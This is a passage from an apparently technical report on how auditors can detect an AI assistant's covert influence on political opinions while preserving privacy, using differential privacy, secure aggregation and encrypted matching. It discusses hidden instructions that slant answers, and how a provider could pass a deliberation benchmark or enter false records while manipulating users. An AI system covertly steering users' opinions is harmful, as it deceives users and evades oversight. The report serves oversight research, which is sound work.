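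Even if every assumption holds, the result applies only to compliers. In the canvassing experiment, these were voters whose households would answer the door, and *Bridging Local and Population Causal Effects* (2026) cautions that the effect on them may not match the effect on the population. In an assistant audit, compliers are people who start using the assistant because of a small incentive. This excludes daily users, who would have used it anyway and whom an auditor probably cares about most. An offer also can't isolate the effect of a system prompt, because the comparison is between the whole product and whatever people would have used instead.

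### Staggered releases

When a provider releases a new model to some countries or subscribers first, an auditor can treat the delay as a natural experiment. The auditor compares the change in opinions among people who got the model early with the change among those still waiting. If support for a policy rises by 3 points in the early group and 2 points in the waiting group, the estimated effect is 1 point. This assumes that opinions in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if paying customers get the model first.

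If the release goes region by region, the auditor can use ordinary opinion polls and needs no private data from the provider. But polls include many people who don't use the assistant. If a fifth of residents use it and it shifts their opinions by 0.03 SD, average opinion in the region shifts by only 0.006 SD, far too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

Auditors also need to know when the assistant changed and how. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out that assistants can change without notice and that researchers can't go back and see how one would have answered last month. Their project, AI Watchman, asks models the same questions every week to build a record. In September 2025, it found that GPT-5 was refusing more prompts about abortion while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication. The refusal rate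 returned to normal a week later.

Metaxa and Engler say such data may reflect a company's policy decisions but can't prove a cause. An influence audit of the same episode would struggle even with a complete record of GPT-5's answers. The debate in Texas could have moved opinions on abortion by itself, and an auditor could not separate its effect from that of the change in GPT-5's behavior unless some users had kept getting the old behavior.

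### Measuring opinions

All five methods can use surveys, which are much more informative if people answer both before and after the change. Velez and colleagues adjusted for up to six earlier answers about UBI from each participant, along with other background data, and got a standard error of 0.018 SD. Without this adjustment, groups of that size would have given a standard error of between 0.035 and 0.04 SD, and matching the adjusted precision would have taken roughly four times as many participants. However, using earlier answers requires linking each person's answers over time.

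Uneven dropout can produce an apparent effect of this size when there is no real one. Suppose an assistant's persuasion changes no one's mind but irritates 5 percent of users so much that they ignore the final survey. If those users were 0.6 SD less favorable to the assistant's position than average, losing them raises the average among the remaining users by 0.03 SD.

This probably didn't happen in the UBI experiment. About 81 percent of each group answered the final survey, which paid $10, and respondents had similar backgrounds across the groups. A commercial audit might do worse, because a survey inside the app never reaches users who have stopped using the app.

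A hidden instruction can affect who ends up discussing a topic. If an auditor saves money by surveying only people who have discussed it, the groups may therefore no longer be comparable. For this reason, Velez and colleagues caution against interpreting the larger effects among people who had a recent opening for UBI as causal.

The survey can also influence people. A weekly question about UBI may get them thinking about the policy, raising it with the assistant, or noticing when the assistant brings it up. The thinking alone shouldn't create a gap between groups that answer the same questions. But raising the subject more often increases exposure, and noticing the assistant's remarks may make people more guarded, so the audit could find a different effect from the one in ordinary use. An auditor can test for this by leaving a random part of each group unsurveyed until the end.

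In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked 4,088 Americans to rate policy proposals before and after a conversation with one of six AI models. About a quarter of them, chosen at random, talked about travel instead of the proposals. Any systematic change in that group's ratings would have come from answering the questions twice or from chatting with an AI at all, not from discussing the policies.

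Users may also influence one another. Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that this is hard to prevent in social media experiments, because replies and reposts carry an intervention's effects from one group to another. The problem should be smaller with an assistant because conversations are private, but people still repeat what they learned to family and friends. If the comparison group picks up a third of a 0.03 SD shift, the measured difference will be only 0.02 SD. Randomizing by household or town reduces spillovers but makes the estimate less precise, because people who live together tend to think alike.

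### Is the shift harmful?

Finding a shift doesn't show that the assistant did anything wrong. Someone who changes their mind after learning how a tax proposal works may be better off. Hewitt and colleagues propose judging an assistant's influence against deliberative polling, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. Participants discuss the issues in small groups, question experts with competing views, and then answer the survey again. People can accept this as a fair way to change minds without agreeing on which way opinions should move.

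The researchers took 65 proposals from four US deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Some were about taxes, benefits, voting and energy, and the rest were about AI chatbots. On average, conversations with the models moved opinions in the same direction as the polls had, on both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). Conversations about travel showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects, even though participants rated them quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment.

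The match was only partial. Deliberation had brought opinions closer together, reducing their standard deviation by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The standard deviation rose by about 0.1 points after the AI conversations, though not clearly more than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Deliberation had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

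The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in the standard. Someone has to choose the briefing material, and no choice is completely free of bias. Polls go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed. All the participants were American. A model might also inform people better than the poll did, in which case it would be wrong to penalize it for moving opinions the other way.

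A more serious problem for an influence audit is that a provider could pass the test while manipulating its users. The benchmark tests for a match across many proposals, so slanted answers on a single policy would barely affect the result. The hidden UBI instruction might even improve an assistant's score on polarization. It made the assistant argue against each person's existing view, which pulls opinions toward the middle, much as deliberation does.

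## How can an average effect be estimated without a central store of records?

Suppose a provider randomly gives half of 10,000 users an assistant with a suspected hidden instruction about UBI and gives the other half the same assistant without it. Everyone then answers a survey question. If one party holds all the answers, estimating the average effect takes a single subtraction. Write Y for a user's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, and W for the version, with 1 for the suspect version and 0 for the ordinary one. The estimate is

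average Y where W = 1, minus average Y where W = 0.

If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the standard error is √(25²/5,000 + 25²/5,000) = 0.5 points. An effect the size of the one in the UBI experiment would be 0.85 points.

Central privacy adds little error, but it requires one party to hold a file of 10,000 people's political opinions. One person's record can change the difference by at most about 1/5,000 + 1/5,000 = 0.0004. The party with the file adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and has a scale equal to that largest possible change divided by ε. At an ε of 1, the noise is typically 0.06 percentage points, and the total error grows by less than 1 percent.

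Keeping records for less time helps a little, although someone still sees each answer when it arrives. Chou (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials without Data Retention*, shows how an experimenter can keep running estimates and delete or anonymize individual records soon after they arrive. Updating a running average requires only the old average, the new answer, and a count that includes it: new average = old average + (new answer − old average)/count.

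### Noise on each device

The user's device knows both the version and the opinion, and the obvious approach under local privacy is to disguise each separately. Ohnishi and Awan analyze a scheme in which the device reports the version by randomized response and adds Laplace noise to the opinion. With a total ε of 1 split evenly between the two, the device reports its true version with probability q = e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5), or about 62 percent. The noise on the opinion has a scale parameter of 2, so its standard deviation is nearly three times the full width of the opinion scale.

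That noise averages out over many users, but the falsely reported versions bias the estimate. Of the users who report the suspect version, only 62 percent really had it, compared with 38 percent of those who report the ordinary version. The gap between the two reported groups is therefore only about 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 of the true effect, and an auditor who ignored this would report a 4-point shift as a shift of about 1 point.

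Since the auditor knows q, the bias is easy to correct. The auditor multiplies the estimate by

C = ρ₀ρ₁ / [p(1 − p)(2q − 1)],

where p is the share of users who got the suspect version, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the expected shares of reports naming each version. Here C is about 4.1. Unfortunately it multiplies the noise too. When ε is small, the squared noise on the opinions grows in proportion to 1/ε², and so does C². The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true effect, is therefore of order 1/(nε⁴) for n users. Halving ε makes it about 16 times larger.

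Ohnishi and Awan do much better by having the device combine the two facts first and disguise only the combination:

A = WY/p − (1 − W)Y/(1 − p).

With an even split, A is 2Y for someone with the suspect version and −2Y for someone with the ordinary one. Averaging A across all users gives the mean opinion in the first group minus the mean in the second, which estimates the effect. Each device adds Laplace noise to A and sends the result. The whole privacy budget goes to this one number and there is no bias to correct, so the mean squared error falls to order 1/(nε²). They prove that no locally private method can beat this rate. In their simulations with 10,000 people and an ε of 1, the mean squared error fell from 0.0568 to 0.0009, reducing the typical error from 24 points to 3.

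For example, if 10,000 users are split evenly between the suspect version and the ordinary one, each device can answer a yes-or-no question by reporting only whether there was a "match", meaning a yes under the suspect version or a no under the ordinary one. If 55 percent answer yes under the suspect version and 50 percent under the ordinary one, 2,750 + 2,500 = 5,250 users match and 4,750 don't. The difference divided by 10,000 is 0.05, which equals the effect. Randomized response at an ε of 1 shrinks the expected figure to 0.023. The auditor recovers 0.05 by dividing by 2q − 1, or 0.46, where q is the probability that a device reports truthfully.

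Ohnishi and Awan's formula for the noise needs a correction if the version each person had must stay secret. They scale the noise to max(1/p, 1/(1 − p)), which is 2 for an even split. This is enough if everyone may know who had which version, because A then lies between 0 and 2 for one group and between −2 and 0 for the other. If the version must be hidden, A could be anything from −2 to 2, so the noise must be scaled to the full range, 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which is 4. With the smaller noise, a nominal ε of 1 is actually 2, and one person's data could change a report's probability by a factor of 7.4 instead of 2.7. Doubling the noise restores the guarantee but raises the mean squared error from 0.0009 to about 0.0033, a typical error of nearly 6 points.

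The device can avoid this by subtracting 0.5 from every opinion first. A then runs only from −1 to 1, so noise scaled to 2 is enough. The estimate stays the same because the 0.5 cancels between the two groups. The error rate is 1/(nε²) either way, so the correction changes only the constant, but an auditor who overlooked it would promise users more privacy than they got.

The device also has to know p. If the provider won't disclose it, the device must send three noisy numbers (WY, (1 − W)Y and W) and split the privacy budget among them. In the same simulations, this raised the mean squared error more than twentyfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0201. So if a regulator can get only one number from a provider, it should ask for p, the share of users who received each version.

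Ohnishi and Awan also offer a Bayesian estimator, which starts from a prior assumption about opinions and updates it with the noisy reports. When privacy is tight, it can report almost no effect whatever the data. In a simulation with a true effect of about 0.1, an ε of 0.1, and version and opinion disguised separately, its estimate missed the true effect by 0.095 on average. Its mean squared error was still only 0.0099, against 0.9872 for the corrected estimator, because an estimate that stays near zero is never far from a true effect of 0.1. In an audit, such an estimate would make a provider that had shifted opinions look innocent.

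In an experiment in Colombia, researchers randomly offered 5,240 students cash transfers for attending school, and Ohnishi and Awan reanalyzed the results with privacy noise. The original analysis estimated that attendance rose by 0.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from −4.2 to 5.4. At an ε of 1, using the combined quantity widened the range to −11.8 to 13.1, and disguising the two facts separately widened it to −89.8 to 55.9. An influence audit might look for an effect of about 0.6 points, which none of these analyses could detect.

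Adjusting for earlier answers made the UBI experiment much more precise, but local privacy makes this harder. Ohnishi and Awan find that adjustment helps only to a limited extent when the privacy budget is small, because each extra variable that leaves the device needs its own share of the budget. An auditor can use less of the budget by adjusting on the device. The survey app keeps the person's first answer, subtracts it from the second and uses only the change as Y. If the assistant argues against each user's view, the app can also flip the sign for users who initially supported UBI, so that a positive number always means movement toward the side the assistant argued. Nobody outside the device then needs to know who supported UBI beforehand.

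Changes in opinion are usually smaller than the opinions themselves, so the auditor can also cap each recorded change, for example at 25 points in either direction. This halves both the range and the noise compared with using the centered opinion. However, a person who moved 40 points then counts as having moved 25, so the estimate can understate a large effect.

Background facts that aren't sensitive can also be used to reduce noise. *Improving the Variance of Differentially Private Randomized Experiments through Clustering* (Javanmard, Mirrokni and Pouget-Abadie, 2025) starts from a simple scheme that keeps each true answer with probability 1 − λ and otherwise replaces it with a random one. The analyst divides the resulting effect by 1 − λ to undo the dilution. The improved scheme sorts people into clusters, such as countries or media markets, and draws each replacement from a noisy tally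 of the answers in the person's own cluster and experimental group. If nine in ten people in a cluster say yes, a replacement will usually be a yes too, which distorts the data less than a coin flip would.

The gain from clustering depends on how alike the people in each cluster are. Americans in the same state disagree widely about UBI, so clustering by state would probably help an audit little. Clustering by party would help more, but party is sensitive, and protecting it uses part of the privacy budget. The method also requires a central party that sees every answer before disguising it. Javanmard and colleagues had in mind an advertising platform that already holds its users' clicks and wants to give advertisers a safer copy. An AI provider would first have to collect its users' opinions.

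### Totals that nobody can break down

If nobody ever sees an individual report, only the total needs protecting, and 10,000 devices can share the job of adding the noise.

Secure aggregation can be used to estimate an average effect without a central store of records. In one common form, each device splits its answer between two servers. To report a 70, it might pick the random number 412, and then send 412 to one server and −342 to the other. Real systems use wrap-around arithmetic so that each piece looks completely random. Each server adds up the pieces it receives, and only the two sums combined give the true total. Neither operator can read an answer unless the two collude.

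Chen and colleagues based their experiment design on this kind of aggregation. They put each outcome on a scale from −1 to 1. Their procedure has four steps.

1. The device takes the outcome X and also its square, X², and randomizes both.
2. Secure aggregation adds up the randomized values separately for each group, which gives the server four noisy totals.
3. The server turns the totals into a mean and a variance for each group. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average.
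4. The server subtracts one mean from the other and calculates a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the effect, that allows for both sampling error and privacy noise.

The server needs the squares to estimate how uncertain its estimate of the effect is, but not to estimate the effect itself. The squares don't need to be very accurate, so Chen and colleagues use 99 percent of the privacy budget for the means.

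To randomize an outcome x, the device simulates m tosses of a slightly biased coin and reports the number of heads. The chance of heads is ½ + θx, where θ is a small number that controls the privacy. If θ is 0.1, the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time for someone at the top of the scale (x = 1) and 40 percent of the time for someone at the bottom (x = −1). The server estimates the mean outcome for a group of n people as (total heads − nm/2)/(nmθ). The reports are whole numbers with a fixed maximum, so they work well with secure aggregation and avoid the small biases that other kinds of noise introduce.

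Under central privacy, the squared error from privacy noise is of order 1/(n²ε²), compared with 1/(nε²) under local privacy. The central noise in the total stays about the same however many people take part, so dividing by n to get an average shrinks it quickly. In the running example, the noise was typically nearly 3 points under local privacy and 0.06 under central privacy. Distributed privacy comes close to the central figure. In Chen and colleagues' simulations at an ε of 1, confidence intervals from distributed privacy were only 9 percent wider than those from central privacy.

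Devices set their noise according to how many people are expected to report, so missing reports weaken the privacy guarantee. About a fifth of participants in the UBI experiment skipped the final survey. If the same share failed to report here, the real ε would be roughly 12 percent higher than planned, so the auditor should set the noise for a smaller turnout.

To form separate totals, the server must be told which version each person had. An auditor could hide this by having each device mark one box in a grid, with a box for every combination of version and answer. Two versions and five possible answers make ten boxes. The ten totals are enough to calculate both means and both variances without revealing to any server which version anyone had.

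The infrastructure for such totals already exists. *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) describes Divvi Up, a service that has processed more than 4.5 billion reports in over three years, at times more than 450 million in a week. It handles sums, counts and histograms such as the grid of boxes. Each device attaches a cryptographic proof that its report is valid, which prevents a tampered app from entering an opinion outside the allowed range but not a false opinion within it.

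The Firefox browser uses Divvi Up to collect usage statistics without learning which websites people visit. According to Mozilla's *Data Collection*, the system also adds differential privacy noise automatically. The nonprofit ISRG, which runs the website-certificate service Let's Encrypt, operates one of the system's two servers.

Jones and Geoghegan say the hardest part of earlier projects was finding an independent organization to run the second server. In an influence audit, the regulator could run the second server and the provider it is investigating could run the first, since the two have little reason to collude.

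### Matching versions to opinions

The description so far assumes that the user's device holds both the version and the opinion. In practice, the provider picks the version on its own servers, and an independent survey collects the opinion. If the provider's app ran the survey, the app would have both, but users would have to trust the company being audited not to keep their answers.

A low-tech solution for volunteers is for the provider's app to show each user a random code, which the user copies into the auditor's survey app. The provider could publish the list of codes in each group after the survey closes, so that users don't learn their version before they answer. Each device then looks up its own code. Javanmard and colleagues treat experimental assignment as public because it is purely random and contains no information about the person.

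This doesn't work if people won't copy a code, or if the survey is already complete and identifies respondents only by email address. Advertisers have the same problem. A platform knows which users were in the group that could see an ad, and the advertiser knows who bought the product, but neither wants to give its records to the other. *Privacy-Preserving Randomized Controlled Trials* (Movahedi, Case and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook solved it. In an audit, the provider takes the platform's place and the survey organization takes the advertiser's.

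Each side has a list of identifiers such as email addresses. It scrambles the list with a secret key and passes the result to the other side, which scrambles it again with its own key. The order in which the keys are applied doesn't change the result, so an address on both lists turns into the same meaningless code. Facebook's version gives both sides a single list of codes for everyone on either list. Each side can find its own people on the combined list but can't tell which of them the other side also has.

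Both sides then enter their records, sorted by code, into a joint encrypted calculation. Facebook used garbled circuits, in which one side encrypts the steps of the calculation and the other carries them out but cannot read the values. The calculation skips people on only one list and adds up the outcomes in each experimental group. It also ignores purchases from before the user could have seen the ad, and an audit could likewise drop answers from before the version changed. The calculation adds noise to the result before anyone sees it.

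In a test with 500 million rows of made-up data, the calculation took 4 hours and 12 minutes and cost an estimated $1,600 in computing, which is cheap for an audit of a large provider. The list includes everyone entered by either side, so the cost depends mostly on how many users the provider enters, even if the survey is small. Movahedi and colleagues also describe a variant whose main calculation grows only with the number of people who appear on both lists.

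Hiding the version takes more noise than hiding the opinion. If opinions run from 0 to R and the groups have n₁ and n₀ people, changing one person's opinion moves the difference by at most R/n₁ or R/n₀, depending on their group. Moving someone to the other group can change it by up to R/n₁ + R/n₀. With equal groups that is twice as much, the same factor of two as in the correction to Ohnishi and Awan's formula. The survey organization would therefore see a noisier result than the provider, unless both agree to treat the version as public.

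A party that dislikes the likely result could try to spoil it by adding too much noise. To prevent this, Movahedi and colleagues have one side prepare a long list of random numbers and let the other side pick which one to use. The calculation then reveals the unused numbers, so the side that picked can check that they look as they should.

One remaining problem is that some people have two accounts, perhaps one for work and one at home, and may have had a different version in each. Movahedi and colleagues call such people contaminated. One variant of their protocol can drop them, while another can only count them. A more serious problem is that the protocol assumes both sides follow the rules and enter true data. Advertisers and platforms both want a correct answer, but a provider under audit may not, and encryption can't detect whether the provider entered a false list of versions.

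The match can also reveal who uses the assistant. Facebook's version shows both sides how many people are on the combined list. If an auditor enters 1,000 addresses, the provider enters a million, and the combined list has 1,000,400 codes, then 600 of the auditor's people are users. If the auditor adds one more address and the combined list doesn't grow, that person is a user too. *PrivacyGo* (2025) proposes that both sides mix in a random number of dummy records, which makes the size of the overlap differentially private. Secure hardware on each side verifies that the software added the dummy records.

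A secure enclave can replace most of this machinery. The enclave first proves which program it is running. The provider then encrypts its list of versions so that only the enclave can decrypt it, and the survey devices encrypt their answers the same way. The program matches the records inside the enclave, calculates the effect, adds noise and releases only the noisy result. Google already runs some of its analytics in enclaves.

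Accuracy is the same as under central privacy, and the program can do calculations that would be slow or awkward under encryption, such as adjusting for six earlier answers. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, someone independent has to read the program, and the raw records are briefly together in one place.

### When nobody randomized

If the provider refuses to run an experiment, an auditor may have to compare users with nonusers and adjust for other differences between them. Many methods adjust with a propensity score, π(X), the estimated chance that someone with traits X uses the assistant. If people in insecure jobs are twice as likely to use it, the analyst gives more weight to the relatively few of them who don't.

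Privacy is harder here because the analyst has to fit a statistical model first. In a flexible model, changing one person's record could in principle change every prediction, and hiding that would take an enormous amount of noise. *Model Agnostic Differentially Private Causal Inference* (Lebeda, Even and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting the data into K parts and fitting ordinary models, with no privacy noise, on each part. Each person's prediction is the average from the K − 1 models that were not fitted on that person's data. One record affects only one of the models, so it can change an averaged prediction by only about 1/K.

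With those predictions they calculate a score for each person:

Γ = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + W(Y − μ₁(X))/π(X) − (1 − W)(Y − μ₀(X))/(1 − π(X)).

Here W is 1 for people who use the assistant, and μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) are the predicted opinions of a person with traits X if they do and don't use it. The first two terms give the predicted effect, and the last two correct it using the gap between the person's real opinion and the prediction. The estimated effect is the average score, and noise is added only to that average. The estimate converges on the true effect if either the opinion model or the propensity model is right.

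Splitting 20,000 respondents into K = 100 parts requires much less noise than K = 10, but each model is then trained on data from only 200 people instead of 2,000.

*PrivATE* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses matching, which compares each person with a few people in the other group who have similar propensity scores. Somebody with an unusual profile could be the match for hundreds of others, and hiding that person's influence would take a lot of noise. PrivATE therefore limits how often anyone can be a match. A lower limit reduces the noise needed but can produce poor matches, so the program chooses a limit that balances the two sources of error. It can protect either the outcome alone or every fact about a person. With only the outcome protected, the estimates were within 20 percent of the target on several datasets at an ε of 0.5. Protecting only the outcome would hide what people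 think of UBI, but not whether they use the assistant.

The most recent method, which is also one of the simplest, comes from *Differentially Private Average Treatment Effect Estimation by Propensity Score Blocking* (Stewardson, White and Groce, 2026). It fits a private model of the propensity score, which here is each person's chance of using the assistant, and then sorts people into blocks of equal width, such as 40 to 60 percent. Within each block, it calculates a noisy count and a noisy sum of outcomes for users and for nonusers, and divides the sums by the counts to get each group's average outcome. The estimate is the mean difference between users and nonusers across blocks, weighted by block size. This method often reduced the error by 75 percent or more compared with earlier private methods.

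The program skips any block with too few users or nonusers, because noise could push a small count close to zero, and dividing by it would give an unreliable result. In an influence audit, this rule may exclude the heaviest users from the estimate, since people who are almost certain to use an assistant have hardly any nonusers to compare with.

To check whether the adjustment worked, an analyst normally compares the two groups trait by trait, adjusts the model and compares them again. Ohnishi and Awan (2024), in *Differentially Private Covariate Balancing Causal Inference*, point out that every comparison reveals more about the data. Their method chooses weights that balance the groups automatically, so the analyst needs fewer checks.

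All four methods need one trusted party to hold the records, so on their own they don't avoid a central file. An auditor could run any of them inside an enclave. The blocking method might also work with secure aggregation, since it needs only counts and sums once the propensity model exists. The auditor could send the model to every device, and each device would work out its own block and mark the box for that block. None of these approaches corrects for traits the auditor didn't measure.

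The table compares the methods. Its error rates include only the error from privacy noise. Every method also has ordinary sampling error, whose square is of order 1/n.

| Method | Whom users must trust | What others can learn | Squared error from privacy noise | Existing use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central privacy | Whoever holds the file | The noisy result, or everything if the file gets out | 1/(n²ε²) | Official statistics, such as the US census |
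| Local privacy, version and opinion separate | Only the software on their device | A noisy version and a noisy opinion for each person | 1/(nε⁴) | None for experiments like this; Apple counts emojis with local privacy |
| Local privacy, one combined number | Only the software on their device | One noisy number for each person | 1/(nε²) | As above |
| Secure aggregation with distributed noise | Two server operators not to collude | Noisy totals, and the version unless devices hide it | 1/(n²ε²) | Firefox usage statistics |
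| Private matching and joint encrypted calculation | Both sides to follow the protocol | The noisy result, and the size of the overlap without dummy records | 1/(n²ε²) | Facebook's measurement of ad effects |
| Secure enclave | The chip's manufacturer and whoever checks the program | The noisy result | 1/(n²ε²) | Some of Google's analytics |
| Private estimators for nonrandomized data | Whoever holds the file, or an enclave | The noisy result | About 1/(K²ε²) with K parts; varies for the others | Research software |

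## How much does privacy cost when the effect is small?

How many more people a private audit needs depends mainly on where the noise is added. For an effect as small as the one in the UBI experiment, adding noise to a total requires only slightly more people. If every device adds its own noise, the audit needs about ten times as many people as an audit without noise that ignores people's earlier opinions, and about fifty times as many as one that uses them. The sample sizes below are original calculations based on inputs from the UBI experiment, not published results.

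On an opinion scale from 0 to 1, the hidden instruction's effect of 0.034 SD is about 0.0116, or just over one percentage point. The conversion uses the experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which the single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5. One SD was therefore about 1.36 points. Dividing by the four points that the scale spans gives 0.34, and 0.034 × 0.34 = 0.0116.

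With two groups of equal size, the total number of people needed is

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²,

where V is the variance of opinion (the SD squared) and δ is the effect. An estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the usual 5 percent level. The extra 0.84 gives a real effect an 80 percent chance of getting that far. Here V is 0.1156 and δ² is 0.000134, so n is about 27,000.

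Adjusting for people's earlier opinions greatly reduces the required sample size, n. Velez and colleagues' adjustment left about 21 percent of the variance, which brings n down to about 5,600.

### Adding the noise

Suppose each person's version can be public, and the audit adds noise to each group's total, under either central or distributed privacy. One person's opinion can change a total by at most 1, so Laplace noise with a variance of 2/ε² is enough. Each group's average is its total divided by n/2, so the noise adds 16/(n²ε²) to the variance of the difference between the averages. With 5,600 people and an ε of 1, that is 0.0000005. Ordinary sampling contributes 0.000017, so the noise increases the variance by 3 percent.

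If each person contributes a change in opinion, which can run from −1 to 1, the range doubles and the noise variance quadruples. The increase is then 12 percent, and about 600 more people would offset it. With distributed noise, the 9 percent gap in Chen and colleagues' simulations would raise the increase to about 14 percent.

Under local privacy, the cheapest option at an ε of 1 is a report of a single bit. The device first turns the opinion into a yes or no at random, so that someone at 0.7 gets a yes 70 percent of the time. It then reports by randomized response whether that answer "matches" the version, as in the earlier yes-or-no example. To undo the randomization, the auditor counts each report as +2.16 or −2.16. The variance of one report is 2.16², or about 4.7, and

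n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4.7/δ²,

which is about 275,000. Laplace noise does worse. It adds a variance of 8 to the roughly 0.46 that comes from the opinions themselves, and n rises to about 500,000.

The table shows how many people are needed at an ε of 1 for the hidden UBI instruction (0.034 SD), the ordinary GPT-4o history summaries (0.14 SD) and one openly persuasive conversation (0.36 SD).

| Method | 0.034 SD | 0.14 SD | 0.36 SD |
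|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 27,000 | 1,600 | 240 |
| No privacy noise, earlier opinions used | 5,600 | 330 | 50 |
| Central or distributed privacy, changes in opinion | 6,200 | 660 | 210 |
| Local privacy, one bit | 275,000 | 16,000 | 2,500 |
| Local privacy, Laplace noise | 500,000 | 29,000 | 4,400 |

Local privacy is practical for large effects, since 2,500 people is an ordinary survey size. For the smallest effect, it rules out most volunteer studies. Velez and colleagues sent 4.97 million invitations, and 2,566 people answered the final survey. At that rate, getting 275,000 answers would take more than 500 million invitations, well over the population of the United States, while getting 6,200 would take about 12 million. A provider with 100 million users could easily recruit 275,000 of them. An auditor who insists on local privacy for a small effect therefore probably needs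 the provider's help with recruitment, even if the provider never sees an answer.

### Why earlier opinions stop helping

Under local privacy, knowing people's earlier opinions helps much less, because most of the error comes from the privacy noise rather than from differences between people. With Laplace noise, using earlier opinions can reduce the variance due to opinions from 0.46 to about 0.10, but the noise still adds 8, so the total falls only from 8.46 to 8.10, or 4 percent. With one-bit reports, using earlier opinions doesn't reduce the variance, which is about 4.7 whether people agree or disagree, because every report is either +2.16 or −2.16.

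Sending the earlier opinions to the auditor as separate noisy numbers is worse still. Ohnishi and Awan tested this in simulations with 10,000 people, splitting the privacy budget equally among the background facts, the opinion and the version. Adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 81 percent at a total ε of 30, by 37 percent at 9, by only 8 percent at 3 and not at all at 0.3. Adjustment relies on the correlation between the background facts and the opinion, which is hidden when both are noisy.

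Even the 8 percent overstates the benefit of adjusting for background facts, because the unadjusted estimate there left a third of the privacy budget unused. When Ohnishi and Awan gave the version and the opinion 1.25 each, a total of 2.5, the unadjusted estimate had an error of 0.0019. The adjusted estimate had an error of 0.0038 at a total of 3. At that level of privacy, the auditor would do better to ignore the background facts and use the whole budget for the version and the opinion.

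Under local privacy, an earlier opinion is useful mainly because it narrows the range of what the device sends. If the device reports only the change in opinion, capped at 25 points in either direction as before, the one-bit method needs about 69,000 people, a quarter as many. But the cap also hides part of the effect. If changes follow a bell curve with the spread left over in the UBI experiment, about a tenth of people would hit the cap, and the number needed would rise to roughly 86,000. That is still a large reduction, but the bell curve is a guess, and it would poorly describe a persuasion campaign that converted a few people completely.

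An audit that collects only totals can keep nearly all of the variance reduction from the method in *Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026). The method subtracts from each person's outcome a prediction, g(X), based on that person's traits. The analyst must choose g without seeing the experiment's data. Random assignment gives both groups the same expected prediction, so subtracting it reduces variance without changing the expected effect. In a private audit, the auditor could fit g to an old poll and send the formula to every device. Each device would subtract the prediction for its user and add only the remainder to the total.

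Alternatively, the auditor can fit the adjustment afterward. *K-Anonymous A/B Testing* (2025) describes a regression that needs only a table with one row for each combination of version and background trait. Each row holds a count and a total. Secure aggregation can produce this table. Every row needs its own noise, however, so a few broad categories of earlier opinion will work better than dozens of narrow ones.

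### The cost of asking again

The UBI experiment had seven weekly surveys and a final one. If eight surveys of the same people split a total ε of 1 equally, each gets 0.125. A device reporting one bit then sends the true bit only 53 percent of the time, and the auditor must count each report as plus or minus 16 to correct for the noise. To detect an effect of 0.034 SD in any single week, the audit needs about 15 million people, 55 times as many as a single survey that used the whole ε.

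Pooling all eight weeks reduces this to about 1.9 million, if the effect is the same every week. That is still seven times what asking once requires, and pooling loses the week-by-week results that were the reason for asking repeatedly.

A better plan is to ask a different group of 275,000 people each week. Eight weeks would require 2.2 million people, but each person would answer only once, with the full ε of 1, and each week's result could be interpreted on its own. The device can still keep an earlier answer for comparison.

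Repeating the survey increases the required sample much less with totals. Under central or distributed privacy, eight surveys of the same people, again sharing an ε of 1, need about 18,500 people instead of 6,200, a threefold increase that a medium-sized provider could easily meet.

### Choosing ε

Worked examples conventionally use an ε of 1, but it is not a standard. OpenDP, which keeps a registry of differential privacy deployments, notes that few guidelines exist for setting ε and that the right value often depends on the context. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that ε values span a wider range in industry than in academic research, and that companies disclose too little about the values they use.

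The ε values also can't be compared directly. *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) points out that the guarantee depends on other choices, including whether the noise is central or local and what the privacy unit is. The privacy unit is what the ε protects, which might be a person, a day of a person's activity or a single word. Most of the examples below come from *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the privacy blogger Ted. The Recorder figure is from *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025).

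| Use | Where the noise enters | ε | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, popular emojis | Local | 4 | One person's reports for one day |
| Microsoft, time spent in Windows apps | Local | 1.672 | One person for six hours |
| Google, new words for the Gboard keyboard | Distributed | 10 on the device, 0.32 after aggregation | One word, with up to 60 per person in 60 days |
| LinkedIn, audience statistics for marketers | Central | 0.15 per query, 34.9 per month | One person, for each analyst |
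| US Census Bureau, where people live and work | Central | 8.6 | One person |
| Microsoft, US broadband coverage | Central | 0.2 | One person |
| Google, topics of Recorder transcripts | Secure enclave | 1 | One person |

Microsoft's ε of 1.672 can add up to 6.7 over a full day, which makes it less strict than Apple's 4 per day despite the smaller number. Apple's can add up to 120 over a month. An audit that asks each person one question, only once, at an ε of 1 gives a much stronger privacy guarantee than either.

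Leaving out the unit can mislead even specialists. Google researchers published a study of city travel with an ε of 0.66, which covered only whether a person had made a trip between two particular places in a particular week. The paper didn't make this explicit, so readers could easily have taken the figure as a guarantee for all of a person's trips. The researchers clarified this after others pointed it out.

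The auditor can work out the effect of each choice of ε on the UBI audit. The second column below shows how certain an attacker who starts with a 10 percent suspicion could become about a person's answer. The local figures use whichever kind of noise needs fewer people, and they don't take earlier opinions into account. The figures for totals use changes in opinion.

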